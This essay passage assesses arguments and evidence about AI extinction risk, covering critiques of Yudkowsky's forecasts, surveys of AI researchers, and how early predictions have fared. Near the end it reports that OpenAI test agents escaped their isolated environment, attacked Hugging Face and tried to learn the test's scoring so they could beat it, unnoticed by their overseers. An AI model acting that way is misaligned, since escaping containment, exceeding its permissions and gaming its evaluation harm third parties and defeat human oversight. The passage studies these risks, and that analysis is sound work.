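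People disagree about whether it helped to be an outsider. AI researchers had reasons to avoid the subject. Deep learning had been unfashionable for years, and when it began to succeed in about 2012, the people who had stuck with it were reluctant to hear that success might be dangerous. Outsiders had less to lose, but someone with no career at stake also suffers little for being wrong, and may not know enough to notice the mistake.

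### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

The advocates' ignorance of the field did the most harm to their forecasts of when and how people would build powerful AI. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, collected examples from Yudkowsky, the most influential advocate. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger deserves no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about it for a long time. Yudkowsky had recently begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought this was frightening newcomers who had little else to go on.

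His clearest examples are two predictions that failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 his institute expected its own AI to surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also began designing a programming language called Flare to build that AI, and promised it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

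In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, for another example, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and writing a program that could reprogram itself. Hanson thought he was underrating computing power and data. Deep learning has needed enormous amounts of both, so Hanson's view has held up better. But Yudkowsky formed his picture when most people thought of AI as something to be coded by hand, and many professionals made the same mistake. Hanson praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

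Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments as nearly decisive when they had large gaps. Many of the arguments depended on AI improving very suddenly, which many researchers in the field have since come to doubt.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology prediction. He later admitted that he had not properly argued for his conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, and that he might drop one of the examples. But he still thought the nanotechnology case was revealing, because few twenty-year-olds decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then spend years working to prevent it.

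This record affects the 0.02 in the table, the probability of a warning even without a real danger. If you think that probability was 0.08 for Yudkowsky, the ratio falls from 5 to 1.25, and his warning raises your probability that the danger is real from 5% to only about 6%.

Yudkowsky also made optimistic mistakes. Until about 2002 he was just as confident that superintelligence would turn out well. His mistakes all show too much confidence, which is a better reason to discount his near-certainty than to assume that the danger is small. In 2008 a reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* asked him how far his failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had written a good deal about why he was slow to see the danger of AI, but not about his failed forecasts.

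The researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly to Garfinkel's conclusion. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made large claims. He wrote that for someone working on a new subject, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He wanted people to correct for the overconfidence and then take Yudkowsky's general worldview seriously.

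Ngo used an example to argue that the correction makes little practical difference. Suppose a donor is considering an organisation whose value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's claims. Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and everyone else gives them 10%. If the donor halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight, the result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. That is twice the 10% the donor would reach by ignoring him, but Ngo thought a factor of two seldom changes a decision about such uncertain work.

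Another commenter replied that it can matter far more than that. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic that could end humanity makes a lasting difference in only one in 10,000 futures, compared with more than half if the chance is below 50%. A funder choosing between the two causes therefore needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

Ngo also argued that effective altruists had moved much closer to Yudkowsky's views over ten years, and that this was better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post. The shift is good evidence only if they moved for reasons of their own. Garfinkel thought many had moved because they respected Yudkowsky, and noted that one of Yudkowsky's essays had a large effect on them although it contained no substantial new argument.

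Ngo is right that Yudkowsky noticed something important early, but being early doesn't make someone a reliable judge of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Garfinkel observed that people can be early because they are more confident than the evidence allows.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI researchers' views matter because they can check more of the argument than most people. Katja Grace has led four large surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Later surveys also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The figures below combine her earlier results with those in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the newest survey.

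| Survey | Median chance of a disaster of this kind | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 10% | 2042 |

The researchers answered the newest survey, which Grace's team published in September 2026, in December 2024. On average, they gave the disaster about an 18% chance, and 51% of them gave it at least 10%. In the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51% did, depending on the wording.

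About 10% of the people Grace's team invited in 2024 replied. If everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was negligible, only about 4% of all those invited would put it at 10% or more. That is an extreme assumption, but people who worry about AI may well be more willing to answer questions about it. Researchers at the leading companies were probably also underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

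Critics also object to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism and repeats the complaint that such speculation distracts from present harms. Grace defends her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and she got similar answers when she asked about extinction in several ways. But wording clearly matters for other questions. In 2024, her team's respondents gave 2042 as the date when all tasks could be automated, but 2098 for all occupations. People whose answers to two such similar questions differ by 56 years do not have precise probabilities in mind, so the step from 5% to 10% may mean less than it seems to.

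Portfolio cites a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict Grace's results, since a person can think disaster has a 10% chance and still be mainly concerned about something more likely. In her newest survey, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

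The surveys show that many researchers think the danger is worth taking seriously but do not share Yudkowsky's near-certainty. They also disagree about what to do. When asked in 2024 what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one and 34% chose a slower one.

The independence of the answers is harder to establish. By 2016 most researchers could have read about *Superintelligence* in a newspaper, and some may have picked a small round number because they had seen others do so. Language models are an extreme example of agreement without independence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the question about extinction and disempowerment. The models' answers clustered around 10%, while human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. Developers train their models on much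 the same human writing, so these answers don't amount to 241 separate opinions.

### Hinton, Bengio and the dissenters

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the most important experts to have changed their minds. Both had played down the danger in the mid-2010s. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about it. He said he had expected machines more intelligent than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away, and no longer thought so. Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023, and both men signed the statement on extinction that May.

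They make better witnesses than the early advocates because they understood the technology as well as anyone and their warning reflected badly on their own life's work. They didn't discover the argument independently, since Bengio had been debating it with his student David Krueger since at least 2015. But they had rejected it before they accepted it, so they weren't simply repeating what they had heard.

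Yann LeCun, the third founder of deep learning, shared the field's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio and still thinks they are wrong. Anyone who counts their views as evidence has to count his too. Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, once compared the fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That comparison is now less convincing as a claim about timing, because the median date in Grace's surveys has moved 19 years closer since 2016. LeCun's objection, that progress will be gradual and people will be able to correct problems as they go, doesn't depend on a late date.

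In September 2026, warnings came from inside the leading companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down.

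These people know the newest systems, but many people in such jobs took them because the early advocates' argument had already persuaded them, so recruitment explains part of the agreement. Irving was one of twelve current and former employees whom the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed for a video series. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found them through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advised viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

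*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His statement is more informative because he had published a list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky in 2022.

Some of the strongest objections concern how a machine would kill everyone. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily produce a virus to do it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he said that the ingredients must be combined in the right order and at the right temperature, and that the process fails if one piece is out of place. If this were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too.

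Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that a superintelligent machine could trick a person into making the virus for it. The machine then wouldn't need to do the physical work, but it would still have to get the biology right. A sufficiently intelligent machine might manage that too, but biologists learn a great deal from slow experiments, and it isn't obvious how far intelligence can replace those experiments. Xing's objection is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of sudden extinction, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in control, because a machine could take over without a virus.

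Other researchers agree that the risks are serious but attribute them more to people than to machines. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, most of whom thought the major risks came from how people might use AI. Nearly half expected AI's long-run effects to be good. But 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 8% found this not at all plausible. The sample is small, but it suggests that a profession can be fairly optimistic about AI's long-run effects while many of its members are alarmed about the next few years.

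### Which early predictions have come true?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be open to disproof and that the prediction of extinction isn't. She is partly right, since nobody can test that prediction. But the advocates and their predecessors also predicted what would happen along the way, and events have tested some of those predictions.

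| Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A fast machine may do damage before its operators understand what it is doing (Wiener, 1960) | Borne out on a small scale |
| A machine may pursue its stated goal in ways its owners do not want (Wiener, 1960) | Borne out |
| Competition will keep development going despite the danger (Vinge, 1993) | Largely borne out so far |
| An ultraintelligent machine by 1978 (Good, 1962) | Contradicted |
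| World-destroying nanotechnology by 2010 (Yudkowsky, 1999) | Contradicted |
| A small team with little computing power will make the breakthrough (Yudkowsky, 2008) | Contradicted by progress so far |
| An even chance of human-level AI by 2028 (Legg, by 2011) | Open, and dependent on the definition |
| Machines that improve themselves faster and faster (Good, 1965) | Not yet demonstrated |
| A superintelligence with the wrong goal destroys humanity (Bostrom, 2002) | Untested |

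The best evidence for Wiener's predictions is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills in an isolated environment when the agents got out and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could beat it. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what was happening.

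L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes the incident as partly what "doomers" had long worried about. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that the pessimists had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until the summer's incidents revived it. The incident supports the claim that capable machines can pursue a goal in dangerous ways. It provides much less support for the claim that they will seek power over people, because the agents were trying to pass a hacking test that rewarded attacking computers.

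Vernor Vinge's point about competition has held up for more than thirty years. But in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were willing to slow down. If they slow down for long, Vinge will have been too pessimistic about what people can agree on. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need an agreement, since any one of them could stop without one.

I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion is closer to being tested than it used to be. Programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* points out that such results don't by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Researchers disagree about how near such an acceleration is. In the poll of 103, 26%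 thought AI could already speed up its own development in this way, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years.

The advocates were therefore most wrong about dates and methods, where a background in AI should have helped most. The experts did little better on dates, since they too have had to bring their forecasts forward. The warnings about goals and control have held up best, and there Wiener's mathematics was more useful than experience of building AI. But Bostrom's argument also requires a machine too powerful for people to stop once they notice the mistake, and in July people noticed and stopped the agents.
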